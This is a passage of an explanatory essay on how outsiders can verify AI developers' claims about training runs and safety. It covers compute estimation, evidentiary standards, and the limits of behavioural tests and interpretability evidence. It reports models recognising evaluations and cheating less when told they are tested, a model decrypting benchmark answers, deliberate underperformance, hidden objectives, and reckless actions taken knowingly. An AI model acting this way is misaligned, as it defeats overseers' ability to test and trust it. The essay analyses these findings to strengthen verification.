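# Checking evidence about AI risk from outside: evidentiary standards and the limits of auditing training runs

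## Training runs, safety claims and the people who check them

Companies that build advanced AI systems make claims about how much computation went into a model, what data it learned from, and which dangerous tasks it failed at in the company's own tests. Governments and rival companies may want to act on these claims, for instance when deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, so they need a way to check them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, defines verification in general terms as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The developer is the party that makes a claim about a model, and the verifier is the outside party that checks it, which could be a regulator, a hired auditor or a foreign government.

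*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and 57 colleagues, 2020) gave the question its present shape by asking what it would take for outsiders to check what AI developers say. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed its own. The paper draws a comparison with airline passengers, who trust an aircraft because of the laws, technologies and institutions around it rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. It calls on AI developers to move from principles to verifiable claims, which it defines as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". Under this definition, evidence does not have to settle a claim with certainty, but it must be able to make the claim more or less likely.

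Many of the claims that matter most concern training, the process that produces a model, so it helps to know what goes on there.

### What happens in a training run

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights. They start out random, and the untrained network produces gibberish. A training run is the computation that uses data to adjust the weights and produce a working model.

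The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out material they do not want. Then comes pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model the task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The chips repeat one short loop:

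1. Take a batch of text from the data set, often millions of tokens.
2. Run it through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. Compute the loss, a number that is low when the network gave high probability to the tokens that really came next.
4. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.
5. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

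In its simplest form, the last step is *new weight = old weight − η × gradient*, where η, the learning rate, is a small number the developer chooses. Developers usually add an optimizer, a procedure that smooths these steps. Common optimizers also store an optimizer state, which consists of two numbers for each weight, a running average of its recent gradients and a running average of their squares. Anyone resuming a run from the middle needs both the weights and the optimizer state for it to continue as it would have without the interruption.

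Chips fail often in a run of this size, so the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights and usually the optimizer state. For a model with 500 billion weights, storing three four-byte numbers per weight takes about six terabytes per checkpoint. A long run can leave many checkpoints, which are among the few lasting records of how the weights changed.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Loss is the usual measure of its quality. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and notes that it does not depend on later training.

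That later training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer runs much the same loop on a smaller, chosen data set, such as good answers to questions or a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, people or automatic checks (such as a program's tests) score the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning complicates any later account of "the training data", because much of what the model learns from is created only during the run. This complication is growing because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, and less from size alone.

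### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses data from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, counts pretraining and fine-tuning together and treats a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP.

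There are two usual ways to estimate the total when nobody has reported it. One starts from the model. Each token passes through the network once, at a cost of about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and computing the gradient costs about twice as much again. That makes six FLOP per weight per token:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 27 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5×10^11) × (2.7×10^13), or 8×10^25 FLOP. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models only the weights used count. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips do 8×10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 8×10^25 FLOP takes ten million seconds, or a little under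 four months.

The two estimates rest on different evidence, so a verifier can check one against the other. A developer who misstated the number of tokens would also have to explain what the chips were doing. Neither estimate is exact. An operation on low-precision numbers needs less hardware than one on high-precision numbers, but the database counts them the same. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no standard way to measure and report compute, so even a willing developer could not give figures comparable with anyone else's.

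Our World in Data noted in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI counts as notable have no figure for training compute, and that many of these are among the newest leading models. The highest estimate is about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Epoch AI set out to list the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it searched partly by test scores, looking for models that did as well as ones known to exceed that threshold. It found that several developers had released too little information for a direct estimate.

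### Four kinds of evidentiary standard

An evidentiary standard is a rule stating what evidence is enough to treat an AI system as acceptably safe, or as dangerous. The phrase can also mean the amount of evidence a government should have before it regulates at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* uses it in that sense, and warns that requiring too much evidence before regulating can make the missing evidence harder to gather. The standards that matter to a verifier apply to particular systems and come in four main kinds.

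The simplest rule is a compute threshold. A government might require a safety review before any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, used on the reasoning that the most capable models have taken the most computation. Its appeal is mainly practical, because chips are physical objects that can be counted, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

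In a capability test, evaluators examine the finished model or a checkpoint from training. For example, a rule might forbid a developer to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators cannot safely test that ability directly, so they choose proxy tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do, and success on those tasks triggers some action, such as holding back the release. *Declare and Justify (2024)* identifies a usually unstated assumption that a model probably lacks the dangerous ability if evaluators cannot get it to do the proxy tasks. How much a model's failure proves therefore depends on which tasks the evaluators chose and how skilfully they tried to get the model to do them.

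A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In some industries, including nuclear power, regulators grant a certificate only if a safety case satisfies them. Brundage and colleagues describe the common format as a top-level claim, the evidence for it, and explicit arguments linking the two. Anthropic has promised something similar. Under its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, Anthropic would write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This case would identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The reviewers gave the promise a low mark because the policy did not set out how the company would demonstrate any of this. A safety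 case can include almost any kind of evidence, so its strength is hard to judge without seeing the whole case.

Finally, a rule can govern how the developer trained the model. For example, it might require the developer to remove detailed material on biological threats from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support for such a rule, citing research in which this kind of filtering kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge. But compliance depends on which documents the developer used, and a verifier who has only the finished weights has no list of them.

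Even if a standard is sound, meaning that dangerous systems do not pass it, people outside the company may be unable to tell whether a system has passed. A good rule about training data is of little use to a government that has to take the developer's word for what the data were.

### Why the developer holds the evidence

At present, outside reviewers mostly have to take the developer's word for how a model was trained. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that even a developer who publishes its code, data and methods has not proved that they produced a particular set of weights. Running the same training twice can give different weights, so a mismatch would not show that the developer had lied. Repeating the training of a leading model would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which few could afford. They add that competition gives developers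 reasons to under-report how much training went into a model.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven things that AI developers have and their opponents in court usually lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, usage logs, expertise, compute, and infrastructure (the software tools for working with the rest). The last three get less attention than they should. A verifier who received a full copy of the training data might have neither the machines to search it nor staff who know what to look for. Cen and colleagues also describe a circular problem in which litigants must show why they need evidence before they can get it, but can't show this without the evidence.

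The best example from Cen and colleagues is TrueAllele, a commercial program that interprets DNA samples and predates today's AI models. Defendants have asked for its source code so they can challenge its results, but courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings that Cen and colleagues found. One court reasoned that the published descriptions of the method were enough. But when experts examined the code of FST, a similar program, they found that it left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation did not mention this omission, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A description of a method can fit many implementations, some of them bad, and the same is surely true of a company's description of its training run.

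Some of the secrecy is legitimate. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, data sets and logs can hold personal information, and publishing the details of a dangerous model might help somebody misuse it. Brundage and colleagues called such concerns justifiable, but saw a problem when they are used to escape scrutiny. Scrutiny is harder still between states, since even the location or capacity of a data centre may be strategically sensitive. Companies can also use secrecy to hide practices they would rather not defend, and outsiders can't easily tell these cases from the legitimate ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data as an example of such a practice.

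AI companies have recently become more forthcoming, but even generous access has limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) conceded that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies, and announced a plan to embed outside evaluators. Evaluators from the research organisation METR saw a good deal of confidential material for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust METR for much of the rest.

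### A claim to test

Suppose a developer publishes this statement about a new model:

> "This model was trained with 8×10^25 FLOP, on the listed data, and we ran no other training of that size."

The statement is invented, but the figure is realistic. It is about a twelfth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has said, as relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. The statement is also the sort that Brundage and colleagues hoped for, narrow enough that it could be false. They warned, however, that narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones people care about, such as safety. In making this statement, the developer doesn't claim that the model is safe. The statement would matter to safety only through a standard, such as a threshold at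 10^26 FLOP or a rule about data.

The sentence contains three different kinds of claim. "8×10^25 FLOP" is a quantity, which a verifier can try to measure from the model or from the hardware. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, it matters how large the measurement error might be, because a true figure 25% higher would reach the threshold.

"On the listed data" is a historical claim that a particular computation produced one set of weights from one set of files. A verifier could read every file on the list without learning whether the developer used them or whether it also used others.

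"We ran no other training of that size" is an absence claim, and the records of the declared run, however complete, are almost no help in checking it. If the developer in the earlier calculation owned 60,000 chips instead of 20,000, the declared run would have used a third of them for just under four months. The rest could have completed two more runs of the same size in that time. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that an auditor might find unreported work by comparing an organisation's computing power with the amount it reports using. To make that comparison, the auditor has to know about all the chips, including any that the developer did not mention.

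## When a standard of evidence is sound and when it can be checked

A verifier who confirmed everything in the developer's statement about its training runs would know a good deal about the model's history but still not know whether the model is dangerous. An evidentiary standard has to connect that history to a conclusion about danger, and it can fail to do so in several ways.

### Soundness, completeness and verifiability

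A standard is sound if no dangerous system passes it, or if dangerous systems pass only with a stated small probability. It is complete if safe systems can pass it in practice. It is independently verifiable if an outside party can check the result without relying on the developer's word.

A standard can have any one of these properties without the other two. A ban on training neural networks of any size is sound, since no system passes, but it rules out harmless spam filters, and no inspector could confirm that nobody was training a small network on a home computer. A rule that a company may release any model its own safety team approves is complete, because safe models will get through. But an overconfident team will also approve dangerous models, and outsiders cannot see what the team knew. A rule that allows only models whose weights fit into a ten-gigabyte file is easy to check, since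 anyone with the file can see its size in seconds, but it shuts out large models that are safe and lets in a small one trained to do harm.

The definition of soundness leaves the probability unspecified. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes that developers should have to prove that their risks are below limits set by regulators, cites the nuclear industry's limit, which requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper offers 1 in 100,000 as an example of an acceptable risk that AI-enabled biological weapons become a major threat to global security. Reactor engineers can calculate their figure from the failure rates of components such as pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable list of components for a neural network.

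Whether outsiders can check a safety claim depends largely on what the developer discloses. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list what an outsider would need to check common kinds of safety claim. For the claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the list includes the prompts, the protocol for judging answers, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the prompts. The gaps in disclosure are widest for the claims with the highest stakes. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition benchmark, but a statement that outside testers found no dangerous help with biological weapons almost never comes with the test protocol or a reason for the threshold. If publishing the material would be dangerous, Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading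 machine-learning conference, to let confidential reviewers see it. Where even that is impossible, they would not let authors use the claim to justify a release. The same principle would suit a regulator, since it gives developers a reason to find a way to show their evidence.

Even with full disclosure, outsiders cannot check whether a model meets a standard that has no stated pass mark. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, a verifier with every record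 of the exercise could form an opinion about the model but could not check whether it had passed.

Cryptographers use the word "sound" more narrowly. They call a proof system sound if a dishonest prover can almost never get a verifier to accept a false statement. A sound standard of evidence, as the term is used here, rejects dangerous systems. Suppose the law allows any training run under 10^26 FLOP, and the developer attaches a flawless proof that its run used 8×10^25. If a model of that size can be dangerous, a dangerous model can pass even though the proof is flawless. The opposite failure occurs when a regulator applies a good rule to forged records.

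### Four premises behind a pass

A verifier who concludes from a body of evidence that a system is acceptably safe relies on four premises:

1. The evidence is authentic. The weights, logs and test results are what the developer says they are.
2. The developer left out nothing relevant.
3. Evidence of this kind, if true, implies low risk.
4. That implication still holds as algorithms improve.

The argument depends on all four, so a verifier who is 90% confident in each and treats them as independent should be only about 66% confident in the whole argument. Better cryptography or closer inspection of data centres can raise confidence that the evidence is authentic and complete, but not that it implies low risk.

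Even experienced outside evaluators partly rely on trust that the evidence they receive is authentic and that nothing important has been left out. METR (2026) judged, with stated uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development. METR had access to the model through an API, the interface customers' programs use, and to questionnaire answers and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses all of this, so readers can discount the judgement accordingly. But the judgement still depends on Anthropic having answered accurately and mentioned whatever mattered. METR also tested a snapshot of the model, recording its observations on 23 September and publishing them on 9 November, so readers have to assume that the released model was close enough to the snapshot.

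The premise about future algorithms is separate because a test result shows only what people could get a model to do with the methods available at the time. *Declare and Justify* warns that new algorithms could make forecasts based on today's evaluations wrong. Evidence that a verifier was right to accept one year may therefore be unreliable the next.

Developers sometimes explain how their evidence supports a conclusion of low risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims. Three of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across many settings is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. A critic who disagrees can therefore say more easily which claim fails. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness,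 a model's ability to recognise a test, may be more common than the company believes. If it is, the results of its alignment tests are weaker evidence, and those results are one of four supports for the claim about unnoticed misalignment.

### How much a passed test is worth

In a behavioural test, the evaluator gives the model inputs and looks at its outputs. *Declare and Justify* sets out three assumptions that must hold before a model's failure at dangerous tasks counts as evidence of safety. First, the evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Second, their proxy tasks must be necessary steps towards the dangerous ones, so that a model unable to do the proxy could not do the dangerous task by another route. Third, the evaluators must have done adequate elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra computation or further training to bring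 out what a model can do.

These assumptions are easier to defend when the worry is misuse by people, because evaluators can give themselves advantages that an outside attacker lacks, such as testing a version without safety training and fine-tuning it further. When the worry is that the model might act against its developers, evaluators have to find the true limit of its abilities, and the model may deliberately underperform. *Declare and Justify* finds no clear way to justify a claim of adequate elicitation in that case.

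Sometimes the tests are too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use the results to set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to draw on other evidence, including trends across earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

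A little arithmetic shows what a pass is worth when a test works fairly well. Suppose that before any testing a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of them pass. The other 900 are safe, and 855 of them pass. The chance that a model is dangerous, given that it passed, is therefore

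*20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%*

Now suppose that dangerous models behave exactly like safe ones under test. The test flags 5% of them too, so 95 of the 100 pass, and the calculation becomes

*95 / (95 + 855) = 10%*

Each pass multiplies the regulator's odds that a model is dangerous by the pass rate of dangerous models divided by that of safe models. When the test works, this ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. When dangerous models behave like safe ones, the ratio is 1, so a pass leaves the regulator's odds unchanged.

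Running more tests can reduce the regulator's uncertainty only so far if some dangerous models recognise all of the tests. Six passes in a row, on independent tests of the same quality, would bring the chance of danger below 1 in 100,000. But the tests are not independent if the same models can evade all of them. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten recognises every test and always behaves like a safe one. Additional tests will catch the other nine-tenths but not the evasive models, so the chance that a model which passes is dangerous never falls below about 1.1%, however many tests the regulator adds.

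The same reasoning explains why tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that writes a working computer exploit during a test can write exploits, whatever its motives. The evaluator should still check how the model succeeded. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. In some cases, the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Those successes were evidence of an impressive ability, but not of the ability to find facts online, which the benchmark was supposed to measure.

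A model may fail a task for several reasons, including weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance. Test results are even harder to interpret when checking for hidden objectives, which are goals a model pursues without revealing them. *Affirmative safety* describes two models that give identical outputs over some set of inputs. One follows its developer's instructions, while the other follows them only when it thinks the evaluator is paying attention. Because their outputs on those inputs are identical, the ratio of their pass rates is 1. Testing more inputs might catch the second model in a slip, so behavioural evidence has some value against an imperfect deceiver, but it cannot establish on its own that a model has no hidden objective.

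### Models that recognise tests

Where current models fall between the 2.3% and the 10% depends on how well they recognise tests and what they do when they recognise one. Research from 2026 makes it fairly clear how well they recognise tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models to tell which were which. For each model, they chose the combination of up to five questions, from a list of 20, that best brought out its ability. They report AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a random transcript from ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

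The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, and the highest scorer overall, Claude Opus 4.6, has since had several successors. Chinese models seem to be showing the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that within a few months they had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level.

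Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on models' unprompted awareness of tests, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores are also sensitive to which model wrote the transcript. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on ordinary transcripts, and ideally would have accounted for none.

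An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning and discards every run that mentions a test may still keep runs in which the model recognized one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the activations of six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The study used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, to derive a direction in the activations that separates the two situations. At the best layer of each network, this direction also separated real conversations from test questions, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no verbal sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and verbal signs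 of awareness stayed below 0.19.

Test questions and real chats also differ in style, which may account for some of the separation. Still, a model's not mentioning that it is being tested is poor evidence that it has not noticed. When Anthropic presented audit transcripts of worrying behaviour, it chose cases in which the model never says that it is in an evaluation, and conceded that this is far from enough to show that the model had not noticed.

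Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is much less settled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) relays a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are under test. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were abilities that varied independently. If so, a verifier can infer from a high score on *EvalDetectBench* that a model could adapt to tests, but can infer little about whether it does.

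In a quick experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, however, peralice (2026) added one line to an environment in which Anthropic's models tend to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The post calls the work very tentative, and most tests contain subtler cues than an explicit announcement. But if the result holds up, a finding from early 2026 that models ignore their own suspicions may already be out of date for the newest models.

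Anthropic's own figures suggest that recognising a test affects a model's choices fairly often. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to score transcripts from its automated behavioural audits. The tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is a good one, because a verifier needs that estimate to repeat the 10% calculation for a real model. Test results are too favourable if the model becomes more careful under test, and too harsh if it misbehaves more because it treats the simulation as harmless.

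Evaluators have responded to this uncertainty in different ways. Apollo Research published its test results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a warning that it could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025). In a later case that Heidari and colleagues describe, an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Declining was probably the sounder choice if a regulator would have read the assessment as a pass. But it also left the regulator with less information, and a standard that requires an outside assessment has to specify what happens when no evaluator is willing to give one.

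### Fragile assurance

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) defines assurance as fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check the claim under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the step from the evidence to the claim. If a developer published every prompt and answer from a large safety test so that anyone could repeat it, its claim that the model has no hidden objective would still be fragile under the second condition. A fragile claim may be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

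They sort safety claims by the evidence that fits them:

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a given capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The table is useful, but it has a row for showing that a capability is present and none for showing that one is absent, although most capability tests exist to support claims of absence. Elsewhere the paper accepts behavioural tests as evidence of narrow limits on capability but not of limits on catastrophic capability. Where the line falls between the two depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities and on whether the model has any reason to hide them.

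Seth and Sankarapu would keep behavioural tests but want laws to state how much these tests can establish. They also want the outside evaluators who already test models before release to add three kinds of evidence from inside the model.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then test the probe on new ones. A successful probe shows that information about deception is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it.

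Activation patching tests whether a model uses the activations at a particular place to produce a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the activations at that place with those from a different input, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If the swap makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests, the activations at that place help cause the refusals.

In a before/after-training comparison, researchers look for the same structure in the base model and in the finished one. If the structure appears only after safety training, that is some evidence that the training produced it.

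The proposed pilot applies all three to one claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The probe must reach an AUROC of 0.95 on examples the developer has not used, disabling the identified components must shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before/after difference must be positive. The verifier then reruns the developer's analysis inside secure hardware, within a fixed budget such as one day on a single H100 chip, and publishes the outcome whether or not the results reproduce.

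This is a sensible experiment, but it does not cover the hardest rows of the table. The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of held-out examples, such as the claim that a model refuses a request. The claim that a model has no hidden objective cannot be decided this way, because nobody can write down examples of every objective a model might have. Success would show that outsiders can check internal evidence for a specific behaviour, but showing that a model has no hidden objective would still need a further argument.

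### What internal evidence has found

Internal evidence can distinguish cases that look alike from outside. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analysis indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. An evaluator who saw only the actions might have attributed them to poor judgement.

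In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using simple material such as contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including scenarios in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With the cut-off set for a 1% false alarm rate, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Seth and Sankarapu base their minimum score on these figures.

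The experiments do not justify putting these rates into the earlier calculation. They measured single responses, not whole models, and the researchers knew which responses were deceptive because they had set up the scenarios. A verifier who suspects an unknown objective has no labelled examples of it. If a probe did catch 95% of the dangerous models that behave perfectly under test, and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, a pass would cut the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.6%.

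Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use during training, then gave it to four teams that did not know its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using interpretability tools, searches of the data and adversarial prompting. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. Seth and Sankarapu present the exercise as a success for interpretability, but the successful teams had better data as well as better tools, so the result does not show how much either contributed. It shows that auditors with deep access can find an objective nobody has told them about, but not how often they would miss one, since there was only one model and the teams had good reason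 to expect a hidden objective.

### Objections to requiring internal evidence

Some critics think that good behavioural tests, organised into a safety case, are enough. Regulators accept probabilistic arguments for aircraft and medical devices without demanding certainty about every component, and these critics see no reason to ask more of AI. Seth and Sankarapu agree for claims that break down into measurable parts. For hidden objectives, they reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while nobody can yet set such limits for an advanced AI system. An AI system may also behave differently when it is being inspected, which an aircraft does not. Safety cases do have the advantage that their conclusions can be revised. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing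 greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But a revision like this follows an unexpected incident, so it comes too late if the first such incident is a catastrophe.

Others reply that interpretability is too immature to carry legal weight. Sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking activations down into simpler features, did worse than plain linear probes on several practical tasks, and in one comparison failed to beat random baselines. Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this, so they propose a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement. They estimate that outsiders could already run probes and smaller patching experiments in secure hardware on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models above about 405 billion weights is still only a goal, so the method mostly can't yet be used on the largest models, where the stakes are highest.

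The objection that internal evidence could be just as fragile is harder to answer. A probe can give consistent results while tracking something unrelated to safety, and a developer that knows the passing score can train a model to produce activations that meet it. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal, and reply that the three methods fail in different ways, so agreement among them means more than any one result. That is true if the methods are independent. In the pilot, however, the verifier reruns the developer's published code, and all three analyses concern one behaviour that the developer chose. A verifier who picked some of the components and comparisons independently would learn more. Seth and Sankarapu also say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support rather than settle for a weaker substitute.

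A government might avoid the absence claim by requiring AI control, an approach to deployment in which developers assume the model may be misaligned and use monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm it could do. Seth and Sankarapu regard control as an answer to a different question, because some laws concern properties of the model itself. But a law can instead address the risk from using a model. If that risk is the regulator's real concern, a standard that limits what the model can do may be easier to satisfy honestly than one that requires proof that the model isn't misaligned. Its soundness would depend on whether the restrictions hold up against a model acting to get around them.

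When a standard calls for internal evidence, the before/after comparison is likely to be the hardest part for an outside verifier. The verifier needs the base model, which developers are reluctant to share for competitive reasons, and must also confirm that the developer trained the finished model from that base.

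## What information a claim about training needs

Most checks on a training run start from the same information, whatever rule the verifier is enforcing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes much of the problem as identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that a verifier can test them. Developers are reluctant to hand all of this over, and some claims can be checked with far less of it than others.

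| Claim | Information that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The run used 8×10^25 FLOP | Weights used per token and tokens processed at every stage, or the number of chips, their speed in practice and the running time |
| These data went in | The files, the order in which the developer used them, and checkpoints saved along the way |
| These data stayed out | A complete list of the data at every stage, including any that other models wrote |
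| Training used this method or reward | The code and settings, the programs or people that scored the model, and the text each of them saw |
| This checkpoint came from this run | The starting weights, the checkpoints in between, and the data and settings that lead from each to the next |

A compute figure is the least intrusive to check, because the verifier can work from totals without seeing the data. But the developer and the verifier have to agree on what counts. They could honestly reach different totals if, for example, the developer repeated a week of training after a hardware fault or paid for another model to write some of the training data.

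Claims about training methods take more information to check. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a developer who says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training, cut a model's toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model. To check this, an outsider needs the training settings, the base checkpoint, the evaluation software and the reward model, a separate network that scores the model's answers during training. Developers almost never release the reward model or the evaluation software.

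The origin of a checkpoint matters because a developer has many versions of what it calls one model. Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to state whether they tested a checkpoint from training, a launch candidate, a version with relaxed refusals, or the system customers use. Aguirre and Millet point out that without some link between versions, a provider could have an auditor certify one model, then deploy a different one without users being able to tell.

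### Signed training records

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six kinds of information that a developer could record during training and attach to the finished model:

- the data sets, their versions and the rules for sampling from them
- the training scripts and configuration
- the software environment, down to the versions of important libraries
- a summary of settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds
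- the type of chip and the versions of its supporting software
- start and end times, with fingerprints of the logs and of the resulting files

This covers much of the table, but a regulator would want more. The list includes the chip type and running time but not the number of chips, so nobody could calculate training compute from it. It also has no separate entry for rewards, although the training scripts may contain them.

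To attach such a record to a model, the developer takes these steps:

1. Run the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. Write a statement about the training that includes the fingerprint.
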